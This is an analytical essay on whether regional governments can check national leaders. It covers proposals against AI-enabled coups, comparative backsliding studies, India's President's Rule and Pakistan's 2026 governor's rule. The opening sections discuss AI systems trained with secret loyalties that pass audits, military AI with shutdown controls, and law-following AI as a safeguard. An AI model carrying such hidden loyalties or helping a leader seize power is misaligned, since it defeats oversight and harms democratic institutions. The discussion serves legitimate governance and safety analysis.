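Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar believe that countermeasures could reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups to a very low level if work on them starts early enough.

Several of their proposals would prevent any small group from having the best AI to itself. They would make AI that is good at general intellectual work and strategy available to the public or, if that is too dangerous, to auditors, oversight bodies, the legislature and many people inside AI projects. They would also have governments buy military AI from several developers. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that one company's system could control a military robot while another company's system could shut it down.

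Regional governments would be natural candidates for access, though they are not on the list of those who should get it. They have public duties and legal departments, and opposition parties run some of them. But they would need their own technical staff and enough money to choose their own suppliers, since a state that bought its AI with a discretionary grant from the centre would not be very independent.

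In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Forethought recommends that the US government keep comprehensive logs of how it uses AI, that software automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee, and that whistleblowers in national security agencies be free to speak to Congress. Forethought argues that AI systems could be easier to audit than human officials because they write out their reasoning and create records as they work. AI companies cannot easily monitor the government's use themselves, since their contracts with it often forbid them to keep any data.

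Audits might still miss a secret loyalty if the developer had trained the system to pass them. Another weakness is that the reports would go to national institutions, which the leader's party may control. A federation could reduce this problem by also sending the reports to regional governments or, in Germany, to the Bundesrat. The centre could reasonably object in some cases, because police and intelligence logs contain sensitive information and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

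The most ambitious proposal is law-following AI: training government AI systems to obey the law rather than just their instructions, so that they refuse unlawful orders as the South Korean commanders did. Forethought lists unsettled questions, including which laws an AI system should follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break them. Rozenshtein adds that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means. A president could also veto a bill requiring law-following AI, or interpret the requirement narrowly.

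Disputes between the centre and a regional government would be a hard test for law-following AI, because each side usually says the law supports it. On AXRP, Filan and Davidson discussed an extreme example in which California illegally declared independence and most of the country supported it. An automated army would have to do something, and Davidson pointed out that its designers would have built in an answer whether or not they had thought about it. He suggested that AI systems could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Filan worried that AI might obey the law too strictly, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain.

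In more ordinary disputes, law-following AI would protect a regional government only as well as the law does. In Germany, it should refuse to help the federal government coerce a Land without the Bundesrat's consent. In the United Kingdom, it would have no grounds to refuse to help close the Scottish Parliament if the UK Parliament repealed the Acts that set it up.

An AI system trained to follow the law would normally carry out a lawful order at once, while a human official who thinks the order is wrong may delay it, leak it or resign. This is a serious weakness against executive aggrandizement, which relies on steps that look lawful.

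### Change could come slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that in many fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

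Kapoor and colleagues make this argument about society in general, but a national government that wanted to automate its work would face similar obstacles. It would have to buy the systems, connect old databases, rewrite procedures and defend itself in court. Regional governments could be another obstacle, particularly where they hold the records and employ the staff. The national government might have to negotiate with each of them or duplicate their work.

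The evidence on how quickly governments adopt AI is mixed. In the Executive Functions conversation, Rozenshtein agreed that enthusiasts tend to forget practical obstacles, and that his predictions could take a long time to come true. But he reported that US federal agencies' uses of generative AI had increased ninefold in one year. According to Forethought, the American military has reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in a raid against Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and to help choose targets in Iran. These examples show that governments can adopt AI quickly when they want to, but they don't show that governments can soon do without the soldiers and officials who use it.

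Kapoor and colleagues list regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political opposition among the things that limit AI's effects. A would-be autocrat might be able to remove some of these obstacles. An executive already weakening the courts and the civil service will find several of them easier to overcome than a hospital or a law firm would. A war or another crisis could give it an excuse to move faster.

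If automation is slow, regional governments will have time to buy their own systems, demand access to records and wait for the next national election. But a small step such as new software for checking tax returns rarely seems worth a constitutional dispute, and a state government might not realise how little the national government still needs it until ten other departments have adopted similar software.

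## Does federalism slow democratic decline? The cross-national evidence

Regional governments have a mixed historical record of restraining national leaders, with fewer test cases than one might expect. How well they could restrain a leader who has advanced AI depends partly on that record.

### Federal and unitary democracies compared

Kaufman and colleagues' *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* compares democracies around the world between 1974 and 2021. It uses scores from V-Dem, a research project that turns country experts' judgements into yearly ratings from 0 to 1. A country counts as a democracy if it scored at least 0.5 for eight years running on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which covers fair elections and the freedoms they depend on. Of the 105 countries that qualify, 18 are federal.

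To detect decline, Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak switched to V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which also covers civil liberties, independent courts and limits on the executive. V-Dem publishes a margin of error with each score. They counted a decline only if the entire margin around a country's new score lay below the margin around its best earlier score. Fifty-two countries met this test, according to their *Appendix*. They then kept only the cases that at least two other sources on democracy confirmed, and dropped some that reflected coups, which left 21.

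| | Federal democracies (18) | Unitary democracies (87) |
|---|---|---|
| Number that backslid | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Of those, number that fell into autocracy | 2 (50%) | 9 (53%) |
| Average fall in the liberal democracy score | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Average fall per year | 0.031 | 0.020 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Democracy fell further and faster in the federations, but Venezuela accounts for most of the gap in how far it fell. Without Venezuela, the average fall in the federations is 0.20.

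Because some federations are highly centralised, Kaufman and colleagues also tried the Regional Authority Index, which scores countries from 0 to 30 on how far regions govern themselves and how much they share in national decisions. The overall score had no significant relationship with backsliding. The self-rule component did in the models using the final 21 cases, where countries whose regions had more self-rule were more likely to backslide, though this result isn't in the article's main text. The relationship was not significant with the original 52 cases, and the models controlled only for whether a country was federal. Kaufman and colleagues call the models exploratory. The results don't suggest that strong regions prevent backsliding, and are only weak evidence that they cause it.

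### Why four federations settle so little

The four federations that backslid were Brazil, India, the United States and Venezuela. Four cases are too few to show whether federalism has an effect. Even if only one of the 18 federations had backslid, the same test would have found no significant difference from the unitary democracies, so federalism could greatly reduce the risk without this comparison detecting it. It could also increase the risk, because the 95% confidence interval around the federal rate of 22% runs from roughly 6% to 48%.

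The comparison of how many countries fell into autocracy is even more fragile, because it depends on how experts classify India. V-Dem now rates India an electoral autocracy, meaning a country whose elections are not sufficiently free and fair. Kaufman and colleagues follow a similar classification but acknowledge that some scholars, such as Ashutosh Varshney, disagree. If Varshney is right, only one of the four federations became an autocracy, and a rate of 25% against 53% would make federalism look protective.

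The choice of filter also affects the result. The original list of 52 countries includes six of the 18 federations (33%) and 46 of the 87 unitary democracies (53%). That gap favours federalism but could be due to chance, and it disappeared when Kaufman and colleagues narrowed the list.

Gardner expects democratic backsliding to end in much the same way in federal and unitary states. These figures are consistent with his view, but with so few cases, federalism could still offer substantial protection that is hard to detect.

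The figures are even less informative about individual countries. Germany is one of the federations that did not backslide, but no German chancellor in those years tried to dismantle democracy, so its federal safeguards were not tested against such an attempt. India did backslide, and a simple count cannot show whether its states slowed the decline. The figures count the United Kingdom as unitary despite devolution, but Spain as federal.

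### Brazil and Venezuela

Because the statistical evidence was inconclusive, Kaufman and colleagues also studied the four federations individually. In the United States, they give much of the credit to state-run elections and state courts. State courts heard most of the 62 lawsuits over the 2020 presidential result, and Donald Trump and his allies lost 61 of the 62. Brazil and Venezuela are useful to compare because both are Latin American federations that elected a president hostile to checks on his power, but only Brazil remained a democracy.

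| | Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro (2019–2022) | Venezuela under Hugo Chávez (1999–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Regional and local governments tax and spend more than any others in Latin America | States depend almost entirely on national money |
| Courts | State and federal courts share authority | The national government controls the whole system |
| Elections | A national court runs them; the president appoints two of its seven members, from the Supreme Federal Court's nominees | A national council runs them; Chávez's allies took it over |
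| Police | Governors command the military police, who keep public order | States have some police, but the National Guard has about 33,000 officers |
| Governors allied with the president | 13 of 27 after the 2018 elections | 14 of 23 after the 2000 elections, 21 of 23 after those of 2004 |

Venezuela had long been a federation mainly in name. Until 1989 the president appointed the governors, and even after voters began to elect them, the states gained little control over money, courts or elections. After Chávez won the presidency in 1998, his supporters dominated the assembly that wrote a new constitution, and his majority in the new single-chamber legislature later enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32. He also sent oil and tax revenue to social programmes and local councils that the national government controlled, bypassing the governors.

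In the early 2000s, opposition governors resisted Chávez by using their police to protect marches against him and control marches in his favour. The government used the National Guard and friendly local forces to protect his supporters' marches and control the opposition's. The governors' police could not match the National Guard. After a faction of the armed forces briefly held Chávez prisoner in 2002, he purged the military and created his own militia. Governors from several parties formed an association to defend the states' interests, but their states differed so much in oil wealth, industry and location that they found it hard to act together.

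Regional office gave Venezuela's opposition national candidates. Current or former governors of Carabobo, Zulia and Miranda were Chávez's main challengers in four presidential elections, and all of them lost. Before the regional and local elections of 2008, the electoral council disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates on corruption charges. Prosecutors then drove Manuel Rosales, the challenger in 2006, into exile.

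Bolsonaro never had a legislative majority like Chávez's. His first coalition in Congress contained 11 parties, and he soon broke with the small party that had nominated him. João Doria and Wilson Witzel of Rio de Janeiro, both allied governors, turned against him, Witzel over Bolsonaro's refusal to take Covid-19 seriously. Only two of the 27 governors did not sign the 2021 promise to keep the state police within the law, so governors from at least 11 of the 13 states that had elected his allies must have signed it.

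Bolsonaro narrowly lost the October 2022 presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and most of the governors allied with Bolsonaro quickly accepted the result. In January 2023, a mob of Bolsonaro supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília. Every governor condemned the attack, including the governor of the Federal District, whom the head of the Supreme Federal Court had suspended over it.

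Kaufman and colleagues accept that Brazil's national courts defended the election more directly than the governors did, and that the armed forces' refusal to challenge the result mattered. Their main claim for federalism is that it helped indirectly, because powerful state politicians kept the national parties fragmented and so denied Bolsonaro the disciplined majority he would have needed to capture the courts. This is plausible, but the case study cannot show how fragmented the parties would have been without federalism. Chávez also had advantages unrelated to federalism, including an oil boom from 2003 and opponents whom many voters associated with a discredited old order.

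The contrast suggests that governors' powers mattered more than their party. After the 2000 elections, the opposition held nine of Venezuela's 23 governorships, a larger share than Bolsonaro's opponents won in 2018, although Brazil also had some unaligned governors. Venezuela fell below Kaufman and colleagues' threshold for democracy in 2003, while the governors elected in 2000 were still in office. The opposition was not reduced to two governorships until 2004, so those losses cannot have caused Venezuela to fall below the threshold.

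India, Germany and the United Kingdom all have parliamentary governments. A prime minister whose party has a majority has legislative support more like Chávez's than Bolsonaro's, while a German chancellor, who usually needs coalition partners, is closer to Bolsonaro's position. The Venezuelan and Brazilian cases help identify which regional powers to examine in the three countries, but they cannot show how much any one power would achieve alone.

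### Why governors resist

In *The Last Check on Presidential Power?*, Álvarez Díaz, González and Nazareno argue that governors in Argentina and Brazil have opposed centralising presidents mainly to protect their own budgets and political autonomy, rather than out of commitment to democracy. They expect resistance to be most effective when the opposition governs more regions than the president's party does, and when those regions are large.

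Their evidence from Argentina dates from November 2024 and concerns President Javier Milei's first year. Milei had to give up the most radical parts of his economic and institutional reforms to get his main bill through Congress, and they credit the governors with much of this. Argentine governors have influence in Congress because provincial party leaders often decide who runs for the national legislature, as Michel (2024) discusses in *The Subnational Roots of Democratic Stability*. But the governors had not stopped Milei's spending cuts or his attacks on the public sector, or united behind a challenger. In Brazil, too, Bolsonaro changed environmental and education policy and reorganised the civil service, though he could not substantially alter the electoral system or the courts.

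It is hard to tell from this how well the governors protected democracy. Much of what Milei gave up concerned taxes, public spending and privatisation, and a governor who blocks a tax reform may simply be defending the province's income. A president could buy off such a governor with more money.

Regional leaders in India, Germany and the United Kingdom also want money and autonomy, so they have a similar reason to resist national executives. Whether they have similar influence over members of the national parliament depends on how their parties choose candidates.

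### Narrow wins in Latin America

It is hard to measure how holding regional office affects an opposition party, because a party that wins many governorships is probably popular, and a popular party would be better at resisting the national government anyway. In an ideal experiment, researchers would assign governorships to parties at random and observe the results.

Very close elections come near to random assignment. Suppose an opposition party wins one state by 1% and loses another by 1%. Luck could easily have reversed either result, so across many such races the states the opposition barely won should resemble those it barely lost. If the party later does better in the states it barely won, holding office is probably the reason.

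Michel collected results from 1,917 races between 1990 and 2021 for the highest directly elected regional office in 18 Latin American and Caribbean democracies. The office was usually governor, but in some smaller countries it was mayor. In 1,368 of the races, one of the top two candidates came from an opposition party and the other from a party in the national government. His main estimate uses the 189 of these races in which the two finished within 3.5 percentage points of each other, counting only their votes. He then looked at how the opposition party did in that region at the next national lower-house election.

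Opposition parties that had narrowly won received a vote share 17.3 percentage points higher than those that had narrowly lost. When Michel included races with margins of up to ten points, the difference was 12.1 points. Opposition parties as a group gained 18.8 points, so the winners were not just taking votes from other opposition parties.

The 17.3-point estimate is imprecise. If regional office made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. The evidence for the opposition as a group is much stronger, because the gap estimated there would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred. Regional office probably does help, but the true effect may well be smaller than 17.3 points, since gains that large would transform most elections.

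Michel also checked whether the close races were comparable. Opposition parties won 47.5% of those with margins under five points, so there was no obvious sign that national governments were stealing them. The regions the opposition narrowly won and those it narrowly lost had similar populations, incomes and past election results. The narrow winners were slightly more likely to be men and had slightly less political experience.

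He measured votes, not the health of democracy, and he warns that the results do not apply to uncompetitive regions or to countries where a leader is already dismantling democracy. The Venezuelan elections he studied end in 2002, before the electoral council began disqualifying opposition candidates on a large scale. An opposition party may gain a lot from a governorship only while the national government lets its candidates run.

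The design also requires regional leaders to be directly elected. India's chief ministers, Germany's Land premiers and Scotland's first minister all owe their positions to a regional parliament, so the estimates do not cover them. In Germany, a party that narrowly wins the most seats may also end up in opposition if the others form a coalition.

### From regional office to parliamentary oversight

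Michel thinks these electoral gains also help protect democracy between elections. Regional office gives the party resources that improve its national legislators' career prospects if they stay loyal, so these legislators question and investigate the government more aggressively. Michel adds that a national leader who wants to use the state against opponents will find it harder to do so through regional governments that opponents run.

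Michel tested the wider argument in 78 democracies between 1990 and 2021. Checks on the national executive strengthened in the year after regional elections in which the opposition won more of the highest regional offices. Legislatures questioned and investigated the executive more, and national executives became somewhat more likely to respect the constitution. The independence of high courts showed no clear change.

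The effects were small. A typical difference in opposition control (one standard deviation) shifted the outcomes by 2–5% of their own standard deviation. The estimates also come from ordinary elections, not close ones, so a government weakening for some other reason might have lost regions and faced tougher questions in parliament at the same time. Michel reduced this problem by controlling for the national government's vote share and checking for earlier trends, but could not eliminate it.

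Michel found similar effects in unitary countries, which challenges Kaufman and colleagues' emphasis on strong regional powers. If he is right, the Scottish Government, which Parliament could legally abolish, could still help restrain a prime minister by strengthening an opposition party at Westminster.

Michel's measure is harder to apply to Germany because coalitions blur who counts as the opposition. From 2005 to 2009, Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats governed nationally with the Social Democrats, and between them the two parties controlled every Land. A Social Democratic premier was hardly Merkel's ally in the way a Christian Democratic one was. Michel therefore ran his analysis twice, first counting every party except the national leader's as the opposition, then counting only parties outside the national government. The results were similar. A worldwide average is a poor guide to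 what opposition states can achieve in India, where the national government has used its powers against them.

Michel also tested whether the opposition's own commitment to democracy matters. When he counted only regional offices held by parties that experts did not rate as anti-pluralist, the estimated effect on oversight halved and was no longer statistically significant. He infers from this that even illiberal opposition parties help to restrain a national leader, because they want a fair chance at the next election. Such a party could still damage democracy in the region it governs. In *Multilevel Regime Decoupling*, a worldwide study of 1990 to 2022, Pérez Sandoval looked for cases in which democracy advanced at one level of government while it eroded at another. The share of such cases rose from 20% in the 1990s to 43% in the following decade.

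## Can the centre dismiss a regional government? India's President's Rule

An opposition party benefits from running a region only while it can stay in office, and in India the centre can remove it. Under Article 356 of the constitution, national governments have taken over states more than a hundred times since 1950, in some cases because nobody could form a state government and in others to remove one that an opposition party had formed. Takeovers fell from about three a year in the 1970s and 1980s to about one a year after the early 1990s. The Supreme Court limited the power in 1994, but other things changed in those years too, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the court caused.

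### How a takeover works

The process usually begins when the governor, whom the centre appoints as formal head of the state, reports to the president that the state's government can no longer be carried on in accordance with the constitution. The report is optional, because the constitution lets the president act on one "or otherwise". India's president is largely ceremonial and follows the national cabinet's advice, so the prime minister really makes the decision. Shankar remarks in *The State of Emergency in India* that President's Rule is in practice "Prime Minister's rule".

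The president then issues a proclamation and takes over the functions of the state government. The chief minister and cabinet lose office, and the governor normally runs the state on the centre's behalf. Parliament takes over the state assembly's power to make laws. The proclamation can suspend the constitutional rules for any state body except the High Court, the state's highest court.

Both houses of Parliament must approve the proclamation within two months or it lapses. If approved, it lasts six months from the day of issue, and Parliament can renew it for six months at a time, up to a total of three years. Parliament can extend it beyond one year only if a formal state of emergency is in force in the country or in part of the state, and the Election Commission certifies that a state election would be too difficult to hold. The president can end President's Rule at any time without Parliament's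 approval.

Article 356 does not define the breakdown that justifies a takeover. Its model was a British law of 1935, opposed by the Congress party, that let colonial governors take over elected provincial governments. When the assembly that wrote India's constitution debated the article in August 1949, H. V. Kamath wanted to limit it to grave threats to a state's peace. He reminded members that Hitler had used an emergency article to destroy German democracy. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, rejected the amendments and said he hoped the article would remain "a dead letter".

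Parliament's vote is the main political safeguard. Shankar argues that it is weak in a parliamentary system, because the party that proposes a takeover usually has the majority to approve it. The upper house is a partial exception because state assemblies elect most of its members, so a party that has won a national election may still lack a majority there.

### Partisan use before 1994

Kerala was an early and famous case. In 1957 its voters elected a communist government, whose plans for land reform and private schools provoked mass protests that the local Congress party joined. On 31 July 1959 Jawaharlal Nehru's national government, also run by Congress, dismissed the communists, although they still had a majority in the state assembly. It justified the dismissal by pointing to the disorder, which was real but which Congress had helped to create.

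Later governments used the power much more often. Newslaundry's *How many times has President's Rule been imposed in India?* (2016) gives these totals:

| Period | Times imposed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1971–1990 | 63 | 3.2 |
| 1991–2010 | 27 | 1.4 |
| 2011–early 2016 | 5 | about 1 |

Nine of the 27 impositions in the third period came in 1991 and 1992, which leaves about one a year from 1993 to 2010. Sources differ slightly on the total. Newslaundry's figures add up to 115, Shankar gives 120 by 2016, and Sharma, in *Modi's Nehru Jacket*, counts 121 from 1950 to 2024.

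The most openly partisan uses of President's Rule came in 1977 and 1980. In 1977 the Janata Party defeated Indira Gandhi's Congress in a national election, after she had ruled for almost two years under a state of emergency. The new government then removed nine Congress state governments, arguing that voters had clearly turned against the party. Gandhi returned to power in 1980 and removed nine state governments run by her opponents, for much the same reason. If a national defeat disqualifies a party from governing a state, state elections give it no independent mandate, and a regional government cannot outlast a change of power at the centre.

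Six of the states took the centre to court in 1977. The Supreme Court did not stop the dismissals, but for the first time it accepted that judges could sometimes review a proclamation. They could intervene if the president had acted in bad faith or on wholly irrelevant grounds, but they could not consider whether the president had enough evidence.

In 1983 the national government appointed a commission under Justice R. S. Sarkaria to examine relations between the centre and the states. Its report covered 75 uses of President's Rule between 1951 and 1987. By Shankar's account, the commission thought 26 of them inevitable. In 13 cases the centre had taken over from a government that still had a majority. In another 15, no one else got a chance to form a government after one fell, and in three more the centre failed to leave a caretaker government in place until an election. That leaves 18,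 which is also the number of governments removed in 1977 and 1980 together. Shankar counts 52 misuses, but if 26 of the 75 were inevitable, there were at most 49.

On these figures, about a third of takeovers were probably justified. Some power of this kind is hard to avoid in a parliamentary system, because a state assembly can split so badly that no government can command a majority.

### The Bommai case

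S. R. Bommai was chief minister of Karnataka in 1989, when Congress governed nationally. Nineteen members of the state assembly withdrew their support, and the governor recommended President's Rule. According to Frontline's *1994*, a magazine account of the case, most of the nineteen were supporting Bommai again before the president dismissed him on 21 April. The governor had not allowed a floor test, an assembly vote on whether Bommai still had a majority.

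Bommai lost in the Karnataka High Court and appealed to the Supreme Court, which combined his case with several others, including three from Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Himachal Pradesh. In December 1992 Hindu nationalists had demolished the Babri Masjid, a mosque in northern India, and the Congress government at the centre responded by dismissing the governments of these three states and of Uttar Pradesh. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, ran all four.

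Nine judges ruled on 11 March 1994. All of them agreed that courts could review a proclamation to some extent. The judges wrote several separate opinions, and a majority supported the following points:

- **Judicial review.** A court can require the national government to produce the material on which the president acted. The constitution bars judges from asking what advice ministers gave the president, but this does not protect the underlying evidence. The headnote to the Supreme Court of India's *S.R. Bommai v. U.O.I* adds that courts can review a proclamation before or after Parliament approves it.
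- **Floor tests.** The proper way to find out whether a state government has lost its majority is a vote in the assembly, not the governor's own estimate.
- **Dissolving an assembly.** The president may suspend a state assembly immediately, but may dissolve it only after both houses of Parliament have approved the proclamation.
- **Restoring a government.** If a proclamation is unconstitutional, a court can bring back the dismissed government and its assembly, even if Parliament has voted for the takeover. A court can also postpone a new state election so that the election does not defeat the lawsuit.
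- **Secularism.** Secularism is part of the constitution's basic structure, and the centre can lawfully remove a state government that sets out to subvert it.

Frontline describes the third point as a limit on dismissing governments, but the official summary in the Rajya Sabha's *Amendment to Article 356* (2005), the record of an upper-house debate, refers only to dissolving assemblies. The centre can therefore still remove a chief minister overnight, but it can no longer dissolve the assembly at the same time. If Parliament or a court rejects the takeover, a chief minister still has a legislature to return to.

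The court found the takeovers of Karnataka, Nagaland and Meghalaya unconstitutional and upheld those of the three BJP-governed states. The winners gained nothing immediately, because their states had elected new governments during the years the case was in court.

The point about secularism gave the centre a reason to dismiss regional governments as well as limits on doing so. In the 2005 debate, two members asked the home minister, Shivraj Patil, whether he would use it against Gujarat's government. Communal violence there in 2002, when Narendra Modi was chief minister, had killed many people, most of them Muslims. Patil would not commit. A stronger power of intervention might have protected Gujarat's Muslims, but Modi would now hold that same power as prime minister.

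Other parts of the ruling are less settled. Shankar says it is unclear whether most of the judges thought a court could check the truth of the facts presented to the president. Some gave examples of situations that would not justify a takeover, such as internal disturbance short of armed rebellion, but the nine did not agree on a list.

Governors can exploit this uncertainty. When Bihar's governor, Buta Singh, recommended President's Rule in March 2005, he quoted paragraph 153 of the judgment in support. *Karnataka circus*, a post on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, points out that the passage came from a minority opinion by Justice K. Ramaswamy.

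Parliament could have removed some of the doubt by amending Article 356, as the Sarkaria commission had recommended. The commission also wanted the centre to warn a state before acting, and to publish its facts and reasons in the proclamation. Patil told the upper house that the government followed the principles of Bommai but did not want to write them into the constitution. He said the centre might need to dissolve a suspended assembly if, for example, parties were bribing its members to change sides.

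### Bihar, Arunachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand

Patil made this argument on 27 April 2005. Less than a month later, his government used it in Bihar. An election there in February had produced no majority, and the assembly had been suspended since March. An alliance that included the BJP seemed close to gathering enough members to govern. The governor reported that the alliance was buying members, and on 23 May the president dissolved the assembly.

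The Supreme Court ruled on 7 October that the dissolution was unconstitutional. In its reasons, published in January 2006, a majority of three judges to two held that a governor could not prevent a government from forming on suspicion of bribery alone. But the court did not revive the assembly, because a new election was about to start. The alliance that the governor had kept out won that election.

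The dispute in Arunachal Pradesh began with a split in the governing Congress party. The governor brought the assembly's next session forward by a month, to December 2015, without the consent of the chief minister, Nabam Tuki. Congress rebels and BJP members then met outside the assembly building and voted to remove Tuki. The centre, by then under Modi, imposed President's Rule on 26 January 2016 and lifted it in February, when a rebel leader became chief minister with the BJP's support.

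On 13 July five Supreme Court judges held that the governor had acted illegally in moving the session. They did not rule on the proclamation, but they restored the position of 15 December 2015. This made Tuki chief minister again, although another government had been in office for five months. Tuki still lacked the votes to stay in office and resigned three days later. Congress chose a new leader, Pema Khandu, who had taken most of its members into the BJP by the end of the year.

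Uttarakhand is the strongest evidence that the Bommai ruling can work. On 18 March 2016 nine Congress members of the assembly sided with the 26 BJP members and demanded a recorded vote on the state's budget bill. The speaker refused and declared the bill passed. The centre argued that the chief minister, Harish Rawat, had lost his majority. It imposed President's Rule on 27 March, a day before he was due to face a floor test.

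Two judges of the Uttarakhand High Court struck down the proclamation on 21 April and ordered a floor test. They wrote that the centre could take over only if constitutional government had become impossible. The Supreme Court suspended their order the next day, restoring President's Rule, because the High Court had announced its decision without releasing a signed copy. Two weeks later the Supreme Court ordered its own floor test. Rawat won it on 10 May and returned to office.

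He might well have lost if everyone elected to the assembly had voted. The speaker had disqualified the nine rebels under a law against changing parties, and the Supreme Court would not let them vote while they were challenging this decision. A floor test is fairer than a governor's guess, but its result can depend on the speaker, who usually comes from the governing party.

| State | When the centre acted | First ruling against it | What the ruling achieved |
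|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka | April 1989 | March 1994, after almost five years | No restoration, because the state had a new government |
| Bihar | May 2005 | October 2005, after four and a half months | No restoration, because an election was about to start |
| Arunachal Pradesh | January 2016 | July 2016, after five and a half months | The chief minister returned but resigned three days later |
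| Uttarakhand | March 2016 | April 2016, after 25 days | The chief minister returned in May after winning a floor test |

The courts have become faster, but a state government can lose its majority in a few weeks. A dismissed chief minister has no jobs to offer, while opponents can promise wavering legislators a place in the next cabinet. A dismissed chief minister returned with a majority only in Uttarakhand, where the High Court ruled within a month.

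### Manipur, 2025–26

The centre also uses President's Rule in states that its own party runs. In Manipur, violence between the Meitei and Kuki-Zo communities had killed more than 250 people since May 2023. The BJP chief minister, N. Biren Singh, resigned in February 2025. The centre imposed President's Rule on 13 February and suspended the assembly without dissolving it. Both houses of Parliament approved the takeover in early April and renewed it that summer.

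President's Rule ended on 4 February 2026, when another BJP politician, Yumnam Khemchand Singh, became chief minister. News On AIR's *BJP MLA- Yumnam Khemchand Singh sworn in as Chief Minister of Manipur* (2026) reports that the national party had sent an observer to oversee the choice of a new leader. Central rule had lasted nine days less than a year, after which the centre could have renewed it only during a formal state of emergency. The approaching limit may well have helped the party settle on a successor.

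The centre wasn't removing an opponent in Manipur, so this case shouldn't be counted as an attack on regional autonomy. Public order had also collapsed in the state, which most defenders of Article 356 would accept as a reason to act. But suspending an assembly can also benefit a ruling party. The BJP kept its members in their seats for almost a year while it looked for a leader they would accept, and it avoided an election it might have lost.

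### Why the centre uses President's Rule less

The drop from about three takeovers a year to about one fits the view that the Supreme Court restrained the centre. Frontline credits the Bommai ruling with ending the summary dismissal of state governments. However, the ruling came during a period, from 1989 to 2014, when national governments lacked a secure majority, so the dates alone cannot show how much of the drop was due to the court and how much to weaker governments.

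A coalition has reason to be careful about imposing President's Rule, because its smaller members are often regional parties that run states themselves and may not want to strengthen a power that the centre could later use against them. Sharma finds that most impositions came under national governments dominated by one party, and usually by one personality. Shankar notes that attempts to use Article 356 increased after the BJP won its own majority in 2014.

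Some evidence also counts against this explanation. The Quint (2016) adjusted for each prime minister's time in office and found that short-lived, insecure governments were more likely to misuse the power. The Janata government of 1977–80 matched Indira Gandhi's record in about a quarter of the time. Coalitions also requested the two takeovers that presidents refused in the late 1990s. A national government that depends on regional parties may well protect the states its partners run while targeting those run by their rivals.

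President K. R. Narayanan sent back a coalition cabinet's proposal to impose President's Rule in Uttar Pradesh in 1997, and the next coalition's proposal to impose it in Bihar in 1998. A president can return a proposal only once and must sign if the cabinet insists. Neither cabinet insisted at the time, probably because it would have had to overrule the head of state in public. This check depends on a president who is willing to embarrass the government, and the governing parties have a large say in choosing the president.

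The national government tried again in Bihar in February 1999, after massacres of low-caste villagers, and this time Narayanan signed. The lower house approved the takeover, but the government did not have the votes in the upper house and withdrew the proclamation in March. Rabri Devi, the chief minister, returned to office less than a month after her dismissal.

The Bommai ruling made the outcome in Bihar possible, although no court decided it. In earlier decades the centre could dissolve an assembly on the day of a takeover, so if Parliament had rejected the takeover two months later, the chief minister would have had no legislature to return to. After 1994 the centre had to keep the assembly in place until both houses had voted. The ruling therefore gave the upper house a real veto, at least when the opposition controls that house. This fits Bednar's theory that imperfect safeguards can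 make up for one another's weaknesses.

From 2014 to 2024, the BJP governed with its own majority in the lower house while the Bommai ruling was in force, so this period partly tests whether coalition government alone explains the decline in President's Rule. If the available counts are comparable, the centre imposed President's Rule no more than about six times between the middle of 2016 and the end of 2024. That is far below the rate of the 1970s and suggests that the decline did not depend on coalitions alone. But the BJP and its allies ran many of the states themselves and had less reason to take them over. The centre could also obstruct an opposition state less visibly, for example through governors who refused assent to its bills.

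The court probably deserves much of the credit, although its remedies often came too late. It made a takeover risky because the centre now has to disclose its evidence, the dismissed government may return, and a dispute that once ended in a day can stay in the news for months. The other checks depend on election results. The BJP lost its lower-house majority in 2024 and has since needed regional parties to govern, but its alliance reached a majority in the upper house the same year, so the veto that saved Rabri Devi's government would no longer protect an opposition state.

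### Pakistan's takeover of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa

Pakistan's constitution contains a similar power, known as governor's rule. On 11 October 2026 the national government used it in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border. The party in office there was Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), whose founder, the former prime minister Imran Khan, is in prison. President Asif Ali Zardari imposed governor's rule on the advice of Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif and declared a state of emergency in the province at the same time.

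The law minister said that terrorist incidents there had risen by 196% in two and a half years and that the provincial government was not supporting the fight against terrorism. According to Radio Pakistan's *President promulgates emergency, governor's rule in KP* (2026), the information minister accused the PTI of an "unholy alliance" with terrorists. The PTI denied this. Raza's *Joint Sitting of Parliament Endorses Emergency, Governor's Rule in KP* (2026) reports that the takeover also followed weeks of tension over a march on Islamabad that the party had announced to demand Khan's release.

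The violence in the province is serious, and a national government cannot ignore a province that will not help contain it. The national government may also have wanted to stop the march. When motives are mixed, Indian judges ask to see the material behind the proclamation.

The governor took over the province with an advisory council of eleven, and the centre sent in the army to support him. It also placed twelve districts under a separate secretariat that answers to the national government. Pakistan Link's *Gohar Moves PHC against Emergency, Governor's Rule in KP* (2026) reports that police took the chief minister, Sohail Afridi, and some of his cabinet into preventive custody. Afridi was not free to gather votes and instruct lawyers, whereas Harish Rawat had been while Uttarakhand was under President's Rule.

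Parliament approved both measures four days after the takeover, according to Geo News' *Parliament endorses emergency measures in KP as TTAP calls off talks* (2026). Raza reports that a procedural motion passed by 214 to 56 at the start of the sitting, and the main votes came after hours of debate. Pakistan's two houses vote on governor's rule in a joint sitting, so the upper house cannot block it alone, whereas India's upper house can block President's Rule.

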